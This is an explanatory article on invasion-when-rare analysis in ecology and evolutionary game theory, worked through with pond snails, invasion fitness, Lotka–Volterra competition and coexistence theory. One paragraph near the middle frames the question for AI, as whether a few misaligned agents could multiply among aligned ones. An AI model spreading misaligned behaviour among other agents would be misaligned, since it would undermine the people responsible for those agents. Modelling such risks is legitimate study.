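# Invasion when rare in ecology and evolutionary game theory

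## Rare newcomers, established populations and growth rates

Invasion when rare is a test that ecologists and evolutionary game theorists use to judge whether a new kind of organism or behavior can enter a population where another kind is established. They imagine a few newcomers among many of the established kind and work out whether the newcomers would multiply or die out. The same calculation applies to weeds, strains of a disease, mutant genes and strategies in a game.

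Suppose a pond holds 9,990 snails of one species. They have lived there for years, and their number is stable because births balance deaths. Ten snails of another species then arrive on a bundle of water plants.

Each of the two species is a *type*, a group whose members share an inherited trait or strategy. A type can also be a mutant line within one species, or all the animals that behave by the same rule. The 9,990 snails are the *resident*, the established type, common enough to set the conditions that every snail in the pond faces, such as how much algae is left, how crowded the stones are, and how many snail-eating fish the pond supports. The ten are the *invader*, a type still so rare that it affects neither the resident nor itself. Even a harmless mutant counts as an invader. A type's *share* is the fraction of the whole population that belongs to it. The population here includes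 both species, so the invader's share is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 percent.

Whether the newcomers spread or die out depends on their *per-capita growth rate*, which is births minus deaths per individual per unit of time. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues work through a case with 0.2 births and 0.1 deaths, which gives a growth rate of 0.1. Suppose these are the newcomers' monthly figures. The residents' number is steady, with 0.1 births and 0.1 deaths per snail, so their growth rate is zero. A population with a constant growth rate r is multiplied by e^(r × t) over a time t, so ten newcomers become about 27 after ten months. At a rate of −0.1, they would shrink to fewer than four.

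Biologists also count offspring over a whole lifetime, which here is the birth rate divided by the death rate, or two young per snail. This number is above one whenever the growth rate is positive, because both mean that births exceed deaths. But it doesn't determine how fast a type multiplies. A longer-lived snail with 0.02 births and 0.01 deaths a month also leaves two young in its lifetime, but its line grows ten times more slowly.

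### What rarity makes simpler

Suppose ten snails of a new type live in a population of ten thousand. If snails meet at random, more than 99.9 percent of a newcomer's encounters are with residents, because 9,990 of the 9,999 other snails are residents. The lecture notes *Dynamics of linear branching processes* explain this by counting pairs. When newcomers make up a small share f of the population, pairs of a newcomer and a resident occur in proportion to f, while pairs of two newcomers occur in proportion to f × f. At a share of 0.1 percent, f is one in a thousand and f × f is one in a million. How newcomers treat each other therefore hardly matters while they are rare. Ten newcomers among thousands gain almost nothing if their type helps its own members generously, and lose almost nothing if its members kill one another on sight.

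This depends on how individuals mix. Ten snails that stay on one lily leaf meet each other all day. *How Should We Define 'Fitness' for General Ecological Scenarios?* (Metz, Nisbet and Geritz, 1992) sets out a very general version of the invasion test, on the condition that long-term or preferential interactions among individuals are negligible. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* (Van Cleve, 2023) explains that groupmates tend to be relatives when animals live in groups and seldom move between them. A type that is rare in the whole population can then be common in its own neighbourhood, and the calculation must account for that.

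Newcomers also barely change their surroundings while they are rare. Ten extra snails eat too little to change the supply of algae, and they add too little to the fishes' diet to bring in more fish. Their births and deaths depend on the pond as the residents have made it, and each newcomer does as well when there are twenty of them as when there are ten. Metz and colleagues describe the invader's numbers with linear equations, in which twice as many newcomers leave twice as many descendants. The exponential growth follows from this linearity. Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, say that one advantage of invasion analysis is that it can, at least in theory, ignore the invader's feedback on the rest of the community. A biologist first works out how the residents live on their own, then calculates one growth rate in those conditions.

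*Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) requires a rare invader to be scarce enough not to affect any species' per-capita growth rate, but numerous enough that chance births and deaths will not wipe it out. A mathematical model with an infinite population meets both conditions because even a tiny fraction of that population can contain arbitrarily many individuals. A real pond may not meet both, since ten snails can all die in one cold week even if their average growth rate is positive, and ten is probably too few to ignore that risk.

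### Odds and the difference between two growth rates

A share cannot grow exponentially for long, because it cannot pass 100 percent. The *odds* can. A type's odds are its share p divided by the share of everyone else, p/(1 − p). With only two types present, that is the number of newcomers divided by the number of residents, here 10/9,990, or about 0.001. Write r_I for the invader's growth rate and r_R for the resident's. Over a time t the newcomers' number is multiplied by e^(r_I × t) and the residents' by e^(r_R × t), and dividing one by the other gives

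odds at time t = odds at the start × e^((r_I − r_R) × t)

Only the difference between the two rates appears. In the pond it is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 a month, and if it stays at 0.1 throughout, the newcomers advance like this:

| Months since arrival | Newcomers' odds | Newcomers' share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 23 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 46 | 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 69 | 0.99 | 49.8% |
| 92 | 9.9 | 90.8% |
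| 115 | 99 | 99.0% |

The odds rise tenfold every 23 months, and the share follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. It takes almost four years to reach 9 percent, then less than two more to reach half. A naturalist who visited the pond once a year might well look for something that suddenly favoured the new species in its fifth year, even though its advantage had been the same since it arrived.

In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2024) recommend using the logarithm of the odds in most cases to follow one microbe's share against another's. On that scale, the curve becomes a straight line whose slope is the difference in growth rates. Extending a straight line through the raw shares often gives a wrong forecast, and extending one through the logarithm of the share tends to overestimate the change once the type is common.

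These results require the difference between the two growth rates to stay constant, but the rates themselves can change. As the pond fills, crowding may lower both species' rates by the same amount. The residents then start to decline and the newcomers grow more slowly, but the difference stays at 0.1 and the table still holds. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin, 2010) shows two ways in which the difference can change. In the first, both types have the same carrying capacity, the number at which a type living alone stops growing, and the faster breeder's advantage shrinks to zero as the habitat fills. The faster breeder would gain share in an empty pond but not in a full one, so a growth rate measured in an empty pond doesn't predict invasion. In the second, the two types affect each other in ways that make the difference depend on their shares of the population. These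 shares barely change while the invader is rare, so the upper rows of the table are much more reliable than the lower ones.

### Growing in number and growing in share

The odds depend on the difference between the two growth rates, so a type can increase in number while its share falls. Suppose heavy rain floods the meadow around the pond and food becomes plentiful. The residents grow at a rate of 0.3 per month and the newcomers at 0.1. After ten months the ten newcomers have become 27, but there are about 200,000 residents, so the newcomers' share has dropped from 0.1 percent to about 0.014 percent.

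Newcomers can also gain share while their numbers fall. Suppose a farm chemical leaks into the water, and the residents decline at a rate of 0.3 a month and the slightly hardier newcomers at 0.1. Ten months later, about 500 residents and fewer than four newcomers are left, but the newcomers' share of the population has risen sevenfold.

Fink and Manhart call the two measures absolute fitness, which predicts a type's numbers, and relative fitness, which predicts its share. Absolute fitness is the right measure for questions about extinction, and relative fitness for whether a mutant will take over. Smith and colleagues point out that models which assign only relative fitness take population size as given, so the model population never shrinks, however poorly its members survive and reproduce.

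If the number of residents is steady, their growth rate is zero, so the difference r_I − r_R is simply r_I, and the newcomers gain share exactly when they gain numbers. Residents that fluctuate but persist without a lasting trend must also have an average growth rate of zero, because with a higher average they would eventually overrun any habitat, and with a lower one they would disappear. Metz and colleagues state this even for populations that fluctuate chaotically, and a lemma in *Permanence via invasion graphs* (2022) extends it to every species in a community of several residents. We can therefore judge an invader by whether its growth rate is above zero. In changing surroundings, we use its long-run average growth rate instead of the single figure used for the snails.

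In laboratory experiments the residents are often still growing, so the newcomer's growth rate has to be compared with theirs. For *Characterizing a stable five-species microbial community for use in experimental evolution*, microbiologists introduced each of five species into every combination of the other four, at one-hundredth of the residents' density. This made 75 treatments, with six replicates each. After a week they counted colonies and calculated each growth rate as the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting density, divided by seven days. They then divided the newcomer's growth rate by that of the rest of the community. As long as the residents are growing, a ratio above one means that the newcomer's share of the community increased.

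Chevin objects to using ratios of growth rates to measure how fast selection works. A newcomer growing at 0.2 against a resident at 0.1 has a ratio of 2, while one growing at 1.1 against a resident at 1.0 has a ratio of 1.1. The newcomer's odds against the resident rise at the same rate in both cases because the difference in growth rates is 0.1. When the resident population is steady, its growth rate is zero, so the ratio is undefined. In a growing culture, the ratio can show whether a newcomer will invade, but the difference is the right measure of speed.

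### How ecologists and game theorists came to ask the same question

Ecologists first wanted to explain how competing species coexist. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra wrote equations for competition between species, and Georgy Gause's experiments popularised the conclusion that coexisting species must differ in their needs. In practice, identifying which needs mattered proved extremely difficult. As Clark and colleagues recount, MacArthur and Levins, and later Turelli, Chesson and Warner, avoided this problem by checking whether each species could increase from rarity while the others were at their steady state. If every species could, they expected them all to coexist. Turelli called this a "heuristic coexistence criterion" because nobody had yet proved it.

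Richard Lewontin brought game theory to biology in 1961, but it caught on only after John Maynard Smith and George Price published their work on animal behaviour in 1973. An animal's gain from fighting or sharing depends on what the others do, so a strategy has no fixed value. W. D. Hamilton had already studied this problem in the ratio of sons to daughters, and he called a ratio "unbeatable" if no alternative could invade against it. Maynard Smith and Price defined the *evolutionarily stable strategy* as one that no rare alternative can displace by selection once nearly everyone uses it. Their invader is a mutant that behaves differently, and its growth is its payoff, measured in survival and offspring.

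Evolutionary game theory makes the same simplifications as ecology when it studies rare newcomers. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, a recent study of individuals who acquire reputations and are judged by moral rules, considers one mutant strategy at a time, assumes that the mutant has a negligible effect on the dynamics, and makes the population large enough to ignore chance. In 1992, Metz and colleagues connected the two fields by defining fitness in general as the long-run growth rate of a rare mutant in the environment the resident creates. They noted that their methods were already well established in studies of invasion in ecological communities. Ecologists who want to explain coexistence still tend to look for newcomers that succeed, while game theorists who want to find a stable strategy tend to look for a resident that no newcomer can invade.

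The later sections apply this question to artificial intelligence, where a type is a group of AI agents that run on the same rules. An AI system is *aligned* if it acts as the people responsible for it intend and *misaligned* otherwise, though each formal model defines the two words more narrowly. The question becomes whether a few misaligned agents could multiply in a population where almost all agents are aligned.

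## Invasion fitness

One birth rate and one death rate are enough to describe newcomers in steady conditions. Real conditions change from year to year, and real animals spend part of their lives too young to breed. *Invasion fitness*, the long-run average growth rate that Metz and colleagues proposed as the general measure of fitness, extends the calculation to these cases. Write N(0) for the invader's number at the start and N(T) for its number after a time T, calculated in the conditions set by the resident, as if the invader never became common enough to alter them. Then

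invasion fitness = (ln N(T) − ln N(0)) / T, as T becomes very long

The natural logarithm, ln, turns repeated multiplication into addition, so the formula gives the average slope of the invader's growth curve on a logarithmic scale. Unless chance deaths eliminate the first few arrivals, a type with positive invasion fitness grows at that rate in the long run, though its numbers may fluctuate widely. A type with negative invasion fitness dies out.

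The definition requires this average to settle on one value. A theorem guarantees that it does, whatever the starting mix of young and old, as long as the environment fluctuates without a lasting trend. Metz (2006), in *Fitness*, includes regular cycles, random weather and chaotic fluctuations. A pond that grows steadily warmer doesn't meet this condition.

Suppose adult snails have 0.2 births and 0.1 deaths a month, as the newcomers in the pond did, but their young now take ten months on average to mature. For simplicity, no young snail dies. Smith and colleagues solve the same problem for plants that grow from seed. If m is the monthly rate at which the young mature, b the birth rate and d the death rate, the growth rate is

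r = ½ × (√((m − d)² + 4bm) − m − d)

With m = 0.1, this is about 0.041 per month, less than half the 0.1 the newcomers would have if they could breed from birth.

### Why the resident's own fitness is zero

Diekmann (2004), in *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics*, shows how a resident's growth rate reaches zero in a chemostat where one nutrient is in short supply. A chemostat is a laboratory vessel into which fresh medium flows at a constant rate while the same volume flows out, carrying microbes with it.

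Suppose the outflow removes microbes at a rate of 0.1 an hour, and each microbe's birth rate is its efficiency times the nutrient's concentration. A resident with an efficiency of 0.5 multiplies and eats the nutrient down until the concentration reaches 0.2, where births equal losses (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). A mutant with an efficiency of 0.8 then has a growth rate of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.06, so it invades. Once common, it lowers the concentration to 0.125, where its own growth rate is zero and the old type's is about −0.04.

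The mutant's advantage disappears as it becomes the resident. R. A. Fisher, a founder of population genetics, knew that average fitness could not keep rising in a population of limited size, and attributed this to a worsening environment. Metz remarks that Fisher's formula still did not capture the return of average fitness to exactly zero.

Whenever the environment affects growth through a single number, such as this concentration, each successful mutant makes the environment harsher. Diekmann calls this the pessimization principle. He also describes a model in which consumers become ever better at catching a prey that cannot recover once it falls below a minimum density. Each improved consumer can invade, and eventually both species go extinct.

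### Counting offspring instead of measuring growth

Lifetime offspring number, R0, is above one exactly when the growth rate is positive. In *Adaptive Dynamics*, Metz (2012) therefore accepts the logarithm of R0 as a stand-in for invasion fitness, but only in an environment that doesn't fluctuate.

The growth rate is roughly ln(R0) divided by the average age at which parents give birth. For snails with 0.105 births and 0.1 deaths per snail per month, R0 is 1.05 and the average age is ten months. The formula gives a growth rate of 0.0049 per month, and the true rate is 0.005. With 0.2 births and the same death rate, it gives 0.069 instead of 0.1, so the approximation is good only when R0 is close to one.

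Measured in an empty pond, either number can give a misleading ranking. Suppose fast-living snails have 0.2 births and 0.1 deaths a month there, so that R0 is 2 and their growth rate is 0.1. Slow-living snails have 0.05 births and 0.02 deaths, so their R0 is higher, at 2.5, and their growth rate is lower, at 0.03. Which of them can invade the other depends on how crowding does its harm:

| Effect of crowding | Resident | Newcomer | Newcomer's growth rate |
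|---|---|---|---|
| Raises every snail's death rate by the same amount | Fast (extra deaths 0.1) | Slow | −0.07 |
| Raises every snail's death rate by the same amount | Slow (extra deaths 0.03) | Fast | +0.07 |
| Kills newborns | Fast (half survive) | Slow | +0.005 |
| Kills newborns | Slow (two-fifths survive) | Fast | −0.02 |

If crowding kills snails of all ages alike, the type with the higher growth rate in an empty pond wins, but if it kills only newborns, the type with the higher R0 wins. Sido Mylius and Odo Diekmann showed in 1995 that the right measure to maximise depends on where in the life cycle crowding acts. *On geometric mean fitness*, a contribution to a recent dispute among philosophers of biology, cites this result as a reason not to define fitness as either measure.

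### Good years and bad years

Suppose that, in the conditions set by the resident, a rare type doubles in good years and falls to 40 percent of its numbers in bad ones, with both kinds of year equally common. One good year and one bad year together multiply its numbers by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The average yearly factor is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89, so the type declines by about 11 percent a year. This *geometric mean* determines long-run growth because yearly growth factors multiply. The arithmetic mean, 1.2, would wrongly imply growth of 20 percent a year. Invasion fitness is the logarithm of the geometric mean, which is the average of ln 2 and ln 0.4, or about −0.11 a year.

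After ten good years and ten bad ones, in any order, 1,000 individuals have become about 107. The arithmetic mean describes the average across many separate populations. If the type arrived in a great many ponds, each with its own weather, its average number per pond after twenty years would be 38 times its starting value. Most of that increase would come from a few ponds with unusually many good years, and in about three ponds out of four the type would be scarcer than when it arrived.

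A type can therefore gain by giving up some of its growth in good years. Suppose a mutant keeps half its numbers each year as dormant eggs, which neither multiply nor die. Its numbers multiply by 1.5 in a good year and by 0.7 in a bad one. Its arithmetic mean growth factor is lower, at 1.1, but a good year and a bad year together multiply its numbers by 1.05, so it slowly increases. Biologists call this strategy *bet hedging*. In the seed model that Smith and colleagues use, plants whose seeds all germinate at once disappear in the first drought year, and selection favours keeping some seeds in the ground.

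### Traits that vary by degrees

Many inherited traits, such as body size, vary continuously. Biologists who study how such traits evolve write invasion fitness as s_x(y), the growth rate of a rare mutant with trait y when every resident has trait x. Since a resident's own fitness is zero, s_x(x) = 0 for every x.

Metz recommends models of the Lotka–Volterra kind for trying out ideas, because their invasion fitness is easy to calculate. Suppose snails differ in the size of food particle that suits them best, and x is the distance of that size from the pond's most plentiful size, in some convenient unit. Snails at x = 0 have the most food. The carrying capacity of each type is

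K(x) = 10,000 × e^(−x²/8)

Snails compete less if they prefer different sizes. Against a mutant with trait y, each resident counts as e^(−(y − x)²/4) of a competitor of the mutant's own type, a fraction that equals 1 when the traits are identical. The resident's number is K(x), so the mutant faces the equivalent of K(x) × e^(−(y − x)²/4) competitors, and it grows if this is less than its own carrying capacity. If a snail without competitors grows at 0.1 a month,

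s_x(y) = 0.1 × (1 − e^(−(y − x)²/4) × K(x)/K(y))

For a resident at 1, the carrying capacity is about 8,825. Mutants at 0 and 2 each face the equivalent of 6,873 competitors. The pond could support 10,000 of the mutant at 0, so that mutant grows at 0.031 a month. It could support only 6,065 of the mutant at 2, which declines at 0.013 a month.

If mutations change a trait only slightly, the trait moves in the direction given by the *selection gradient*, the slope of s_x(y) with respect to the mutant's trait, measured at y = x. A positive gradient favours slightly higher values and a negative one slightly lower values. Here the gradient is −0.025x, which is negative above zero and positive below it, so small mutations move the population towards the most plentiful food from either side. The strength of competition between unlike snails doesn't affect the gradient, because two nearly identical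 snails compete at almost full strength.

Biologists usually map the signs of s_x(y) on a *pairwise invasibility plot*, with the resident's trait on the horizontal axis and the mutant's on the vertical axis. A plus marks where the mutant can invade, and a minus marks where it can't. On the diagonal, mutant and resident have the same trait, so the mutant is neutral. A mutation is a vertical move from the diagonal, starting at the resident's trait. If the move ends in a minus area, the mutant fails. If it ends in a plus area, the mutant invades and, in the simplest case, replaces the resident, which is a horizontal move back to the diagonal. Repeated replacements trace a staircase.

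In the snail model, the boundary between plus and minus consists of two straight lines, the diagonal y = x and the line y = 3x. If snails compete more strongly across different food sizes, so that the fraction is e^(−(y − x)²/16), the line y = −3x replaces y = 3x. Each row below describes what a reader would find on the vertical line above one resident's trait:

| Resident's trait | Mutants that can invade if unlike snails compete weakly | Mutants that can invade if unlike snails compete strongly |
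|---|---|---|
| −1 | above −1 or below −3 | between −1 and 3 |
| −0.5 | above −0.5 or below −1.5 | between −0.5 and 1.5 |
| 0 | all others | none |
| 0.5 | below 0.5 or above 1.5 | between −1.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 | below 1 or above 3 | between −3 and 1 |

### Arriving at a trait and staying there

Evolution moves towards x = 0 in both versions of the snail model. A trait is *convergence stable* if successful small mutations move a population with a nearby trait value closer to it. At an evolutionarily stable strategy, every mutant has negative invasion fitness. x = 0 has both properties when unlike snails compete strongly, and evolution stops there. When they compete weakly, x = 0 is still convergence stable, but every mutant can invade it.

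For example, a mutant snail with trait value 1 in a pond of snails with trait value 0 has a carrying capacity 12 percent lower because its food is less plentiful. If unlike snails compete weakly, the mutant escapes 22 percent of the competition, which outweighs this loss, and its numbers grow. If they compete strongly, it escapes only 6 percent and its numbers decline. Metz compares the case of weak competition to a gold rush, in which the richest spot attracts so many diggers that a newcomer does better some distance away.

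When unlike snails compete weakly, types on either side of zero can each invade the other, so neither excludes the other. If the pond contains snails at −0.5 and 0.5, about 5,450 of each, a mutant at 0 faces the equivalent of 10,240 competitors. This exceeds its carrying capacity of 10,000, so it fails to invade. A mutant at 0.7 faces the equivalent of about 9,200 competitors, below its carrying capacity of about 9,400, so it invades. The two groups move further apart, which is called *evolutionary branching*, and x = 0 is a branching point.

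Two coexisting types don't always diverge. With strong competition between unlike snails, the types at −0.5 and 0.5 can also invade each other, but a mutant at 0 faces only about 9,840 competitors, so its numbers grow. The population then returns to a single type at the centre. Diekmann therefore warns that when two types stably coexist in a model, one should also check whether mutations bring them together or drive them apart. In one model he mentions, coexisting strains of an infection turned out to be converging.

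Evolution may never reach a trait, even if no nearby mutant can invade it. If a population starts slightly away from such a trait, successful mutants take it further away. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund call this kind of trait a Garden of Eden, because a population can stay there but cannot return after leaving.

Metz and colleagues noted in 1992 that evolution can approach a trait that isn't evolutionarily stable, but they considered the theory of what happens next incomplete. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998) set out a general framework for such cases in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching of the evolutionary tree*. They classify *singular strategies*, traits at which the selection gradient is zero, by whether mutants can invade the trait, whether evolution approaches it, whether it can itself invade when rare, and whether two types near it can each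 invade the other. Except in borderline cases, the curvature of s_x(y) around the singular strategy determines all four properties.

### What the theory assumes

These results rest on simplifying assumptions. Offspring inherit their parent's trait exactly, as in organisms that clone themselves. Favourable mutations are so rare that each one has spread or failed before the next appears, and each changes the trait only a little. Before the mutant arrives, the resident population has settled into a lasting pattern, which may be a constant size or regular or irregular fluctuations. If the resident could settle into more than one pattern, s_x(y) may have a different value for each.

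Metz concedes that evolution is seldom as slow relative to ecology as the theory requires, but he defends the theory as a way to see the larger picture despite errors in detail. Laboratory populations, for example, usually respond quickly to selection because they already contain plenty of genetic variation, which seems to contradict the assumption that useful mutations are rare. He answers that wild populations are probably close to an evolutionarily stable trait most of the time. Variants near such a trait differ little in fitness, so they accumulate, and breeders select from them.

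The test for a first invasion still works quite well when organisms reproduce sexually. A rare mutant gene occurs almost entirely in individuals that carry one copy and mate with residents, so it passes from generation to generation much as a clone would. Branching is harder to reconcile with sex, because parents from opposite extremes tend to have intermediate young. Two separate groups can form only if similar individuals mate with each other, as happens among insects that mate on the plants they feed on. Metz expects such mating habits to evolve easily, but he acknowledges that most geneticists who study speciation disagree.

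### Whether one measure serves every purpose

Biologists largely agree that the sign of invasion fitness indicates whether a rare type tends to grow in a large population, but they disagree about whether it should be called fitness in general. Metz argues that it can serve as a common reference for a wide range of ecological situations, and that other measures can substitute for it when conditions allow. He admits that it is very difficult to measure directly, and that a single measurement is of little use because what matters is how the value varies among mutants and environments.

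Several philosophers had instead defined fitness as the geometric mean number of offspring. Peter Takacs and Pierrick Bourrat objected in 2022 that a continuous growth rate was more general. *On geometric mean fitness*, written in reply, treats that growth rate as the logarithm of the average yearly factor. For the type that doubles or falls to 0.4 of its size each year, this gives ln 1.2, or +0.18, which has the wrong sign. The correct measure, even in continuous time, is the long-run rate of −0.11. Smith and colleagues, who include Takacs and Bourrat, average the logarithms of the yearly factors and also get −0.11. In this example, the two sides agree on which type declines but disagree about what to call a growth rate.

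The reply concludes that no measure is universally correct and that biologists should choose one to fit the model and the question. They can justify the choice by showing that the type with the highest value is evolutionarily stable. Smith and colleagues, in a preprint last revised in November 2025, also favour using several measures. They start from birth, death and growth rates and derive whatever quantity describes the long-term fate of a lineage.

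Smith and colleagues' main new proposal concerns types that coexist. Two coexisting types both have a long-run growth rate of zero, even if one is abundant and secure and the other is scarce and in danger of dying out. They would add up the numbers of a mutant's descendants over time, from its arrival until its line dies out, and compare the total with the one obtained when the two types exchange roles. The total is approximately the probability that the mutant becomes established, times how long its line then lasts, times its average abundance during that period. A type that invades easily but remains scarce and soon disappears therefore has a low total, even if its growth rate on arrival was high.

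## Two competitors in the Lotka–Volterra model

The snails that preferred different sizes of food competed according to the equations that Lotka and Volterra wrote in the 1920s and 1930s. Excluding exact ties, these equations allow four outcomes for two species, and two invasion tests are enough to tell which will occur.

### The equations and their symbols

For species 1 and species 2, the equations are

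dN1/dt = r1 × N1 × (1 − (N1 + a12 × N2)/K1)

dN2/dt = r2 × N2 × (1 − (N2 + a21 × N1)/K2)

N1 and N2 are the population sizes of the two species, and dN1/dt is the rate at which N1 changes. r1 is the per-capita growth rate of species 1 when it is scarce and has no competitors, and K1 is its carrying capacity. r2 and K2 are the same quantities for species 2.

a12 and a21 are *competition coefficients*. A competition coefficient measures how much one individual of another type holds back a type's growth, relative to one of its own. The first digit marks the species that suffers and the second marks the species that does the harm. If a12 is 0.6, ten individuals of species 2 hold species 1 back as much as six more of its own kind would.

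The sum N1 + a12 × N2 is the number of competitors that species 1 faces, counted in individuals of species 1. Species 1 grows when this number is below K1, stops growing when it equals K1, and declines when it is above K1. The model assumes that each additional competitor of a given species lowers the per-capita growth rate by the same amount, and that every individual competes with every other.

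### When a rare newcomer can grow

Suppose species 2 is the resident. Living alone, it settles where its growth stops, at N2 = K2. A few individuals of species 1 then arrive. Because they are rare, N1 drops out of the bracket and N2 stays at K2. Dividing the first equation by N1 gives the growth rate per newcomer:

invasion growth rate of species 1 = r1 × (1 − a12 × K2/K1)

This is positive exactly when K1 > a12 × K2. The same comparison of carrying capacity with equivalent competitors determined which snails could invade. By the same steps, species 2 can invade a population of species 1 when K2 > a21 × K1.

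r1 is missing from the condition. It sets how fast the newcomers multiply or disappear, but it doesn't affect which of the two happens.

Dividing both sides of the condition by K1 × K2 gives 1/K2 > a12/K1. The left side is the fraction by which each resident reduces its own species' maximum growth rate, and the right side is the fraction by which it reduces the newcomers' maximum growth rate. So the newcomers can grow if each resident holds back its own species more than it holds back the newcomers. *The Invasion Criterion* (2019), a review of the method, states the general principle similarly: all the species can increase when rare if competition within species is stronger than competition between them.

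### Four outcomes

Each species either passes or fails its invasion test, which makes four combinations:

| K1 and K2 | a12 and a21 | Species 1 when rare | Species 2 when rare | Final numbers of species 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 100 | 0.6 and 0.9 | Faces 60, has room for 80: grows | Faces 72, has room for 100: grows | About 43 and 61 |
| 120 and 100 | 0.7 and 0.9 | Faces 70, has room for 120: grows | Faces 108, has room for 100: shrinks | 120 and 0 |
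| 100 and 120 | 0.9 and 0.7 | Faces 108, has room for 100: shrinks | Faces 70, has room for 120: grows | 0 and 120 |
| 100 and 100 | 1.2 and 1.2 | Faces 120, has room for 100: shrinks | Faces 120, has room for 100: shrinks | 100 and 0, or 0 and 100 |

In the first row, each species can grow when rare against the other, which is called *mutual invasibility*. Both species stop growing when N1 + 0.6 × N2 = 80 and N2 + 0.9 × N1 = 100. Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.46 × N1 = 20, so N1 is about 43 and N2 about 61. Their total is about 104, more than either species would reach alone.

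In the second row, species 1 invades and species 2 can't return, so species 1 replaces it. This happens even though both competition coefficients are below 1, because species 1 has the larger carrying capacity. Each individual of species 1 lowers its own species' growth rate by 1/120 (0.83 percent) of the maximum and that of species 2 by 0.9/100 (0.9 percent), so it harms its competitor more than its own species. The third row is the same case with the labels swapped.

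The last row describes a *priority effect*. Neither species can invade the other, so whichever is established first stays. Coefficients above 1 mean that individuals harm the other species more than their own, as when two species poison each other. If r is 0.1 a month for both species, newcomers of either decline at 0.02 a month in a population of the other. The equations also have an unstable balance point at about 45 of each. If one species gets slightly ahead, it suppresses the other, which then suppresses it less, and the gap widens.

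Suppose a pond refills after a drought, and 12 snails of species 1 and 10 of species 2 survive. Both multiply at first because there is room. As the pond fills, species 2 declines to zero and species 1 reaches 100. If 10 snails of species 1 and 12 of species 2 had survived, species 2 would have won. Once 100 residents are established, more than 100 snails of the other species would have to arrive at once to replace them. A biologist who finds only species 1 in such a pond therefore can't conclude that it is the better competitor. Competition between two strategies in an evolutionary game has the same four possible outcomes as competition between two species.

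### How a weaker competitor can get in

If two species need exactly the same thing, at most one of them can pass its invasion test. In the chemostat, the microbe that could live on less of the nutrient replaced the other. Ecologists long argued that repeated disturbances to the supply would slow or prevent such a replacement. Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, show that such disturbances make no difference in a model of two species that need nest sites. Each species' growth rate rises linearly with the fraction of empty sites, so its average growth rate depends only on the average of that fraction. The species that can persist with a lower average fraction of empty sites replaces the other, and the fluctuations don't change how quickly this happens.

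The result can change if the weaker species uses a resource that the stronger one doesn't. Suppose the habitat could support 100 of species 2 but only 80 of species 1, and both competition coefficients equal c. If the two species eat the same foods in the same proportions, c is 1. An established population of species 2 then limits species 1 as much as 100 of its own members would, which is more than the 80 the habitat can support, so species 1 disappears. If species 1 also eats some food that species 2 doesn't, c is lower. At c = 0.9, the equivalent is 90 members, and species 1 still fails. At 0.7, it is 70, so species 1 invades, and the populations settle at about 20 of species 1 and 86 of species 2. At 0.5, they settle at 40 and 80.

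Species 1 uses the habitat no better in the last case than in the first. It invades because the residents leave part of the habitat unused, and it remains the less common species. So a successful invasion is weak evidence that the invader is superior. A failed invasion is also weak evidence of inferiority, since a priority effect can keep out an equal competitor.

### Niche overlap and the fitness ratio

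Peter Chesson, an ecologist who developed much of the modern theory of coexistence, separates two influences on the outcome. One is how far the species compete for the same things, and the other is how strong each competitor is overall. For two Lotka–Volterra competitors, the two measures are

niche overlap = √(a12 × a21)

fitness ratio = (K1/K2) × √(a21/a12)

Both species can invade, and therefore coexist, when

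niche overlap < fitness ratio < 1/niche overlap

This comes from rearranging the two invasion conditions. The condition for species 1, K1 > a12 × K2, is the same as K1/K2 > a12. Multiplying both sides by √(a21/a12) turns the left side into the fitness ratio and the right side into the niche overlap. The condition for species 2 gives the upper limit in the same way.

In the coexistence case, the niche overlap is √0.54, or about 0.73. The fitness ratio is 0.8 × √1.5, or about 0.98, which lies between 0.73 and 1.36, so both species persist. The ratio is close to 1 even though species 2 has the larger carrying capacity, because an individual of species 1 harms species 2 more than an individual of species 2 harms species 1.

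When species 1 replaces species 2, the overlap is 0.79 and the ratio is 1.36, which is above the upper limit of 1.26. In the priority effect, the ratio is exactly 1, but the overlap is 1.2. The lower limit is then above the upper one, so no ratio allows coexistence.

Barabás and colleagues accept the mathematics but object to how ecologists use it. Almost any change in a species' biology alters both niche overlap and the fitness ratio, yet many ecologists plot them as separate axes, as if one could vary while the other stayed the same. Suppose species 1 in the coexistence case stops eating one of species 2's foods, and a21 falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The niche overlap falls from 0.73 to 0.55, and the fitness ratio from 0.98 to 0.73. Species 1's prospects as an invader are unchanged, since it still faces 60 competitors and has room for 80. Only species 2 gains, because it now faces 40 competitors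 instead of 72.

Barabás and colleagues argue that as two species become more similar, their difference in competitive strength shrinks in proportion to the difference between them, while the stabilizing effect of their niche difference shrinks with its square. They are answering ecologists who treated niche difference and difference in strength as independent. Some of those ecologists argued that very similar species should coexist easily, because species nearly equal in strength need only a slight niche difference.

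For example, among the snails that compete weakly across different food sizes, those with trait values of 1 and 0.9 have a niche overlap of 0.9975, so they could coexist only if their fitness ratio were within about 0.25 percent of 1. But the snails at 0.9 have more plentiful food and a carrying capacity 2.4 percent higher, so they replace the others. At 1 and 0.99, the advantage is ten times smaller, about 0.25 percent, but the snails at 0.99 still replace the others because the range of fitness ratios that allows coexistence is a hundred times narrower, within about 0.0025 percent of 1. Snails at 1 and 0.3 can coexist because their food differs enough.

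Barabás and colleagues also object to the word "fitness" here, because coexisting species have the same long-run growth rate, zero, and so are equally fit in the evolutionary sense, whatever their fitness ratio. They prefer to call the quantity a competitive advantage, and add that it depends on which species are competing.

A more general definition of stabilization, which Chesson introduced in 2003, is the average of all the species' invasion growth rates, suitably scaled. Barabás and colleagues point out that scaled rates of 10 and 10 have the same average as 21 and −1, although the species coexist only in the first case. In their view, such measures summarize the invasion growth rates and contain no information that the rates lack. They grant that the summaries can help. For example, Simon Stump and Chesson used them to show that a trade-off between competing well and escaping predators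 mainly affected which species won and gave little advantage to rare ones.

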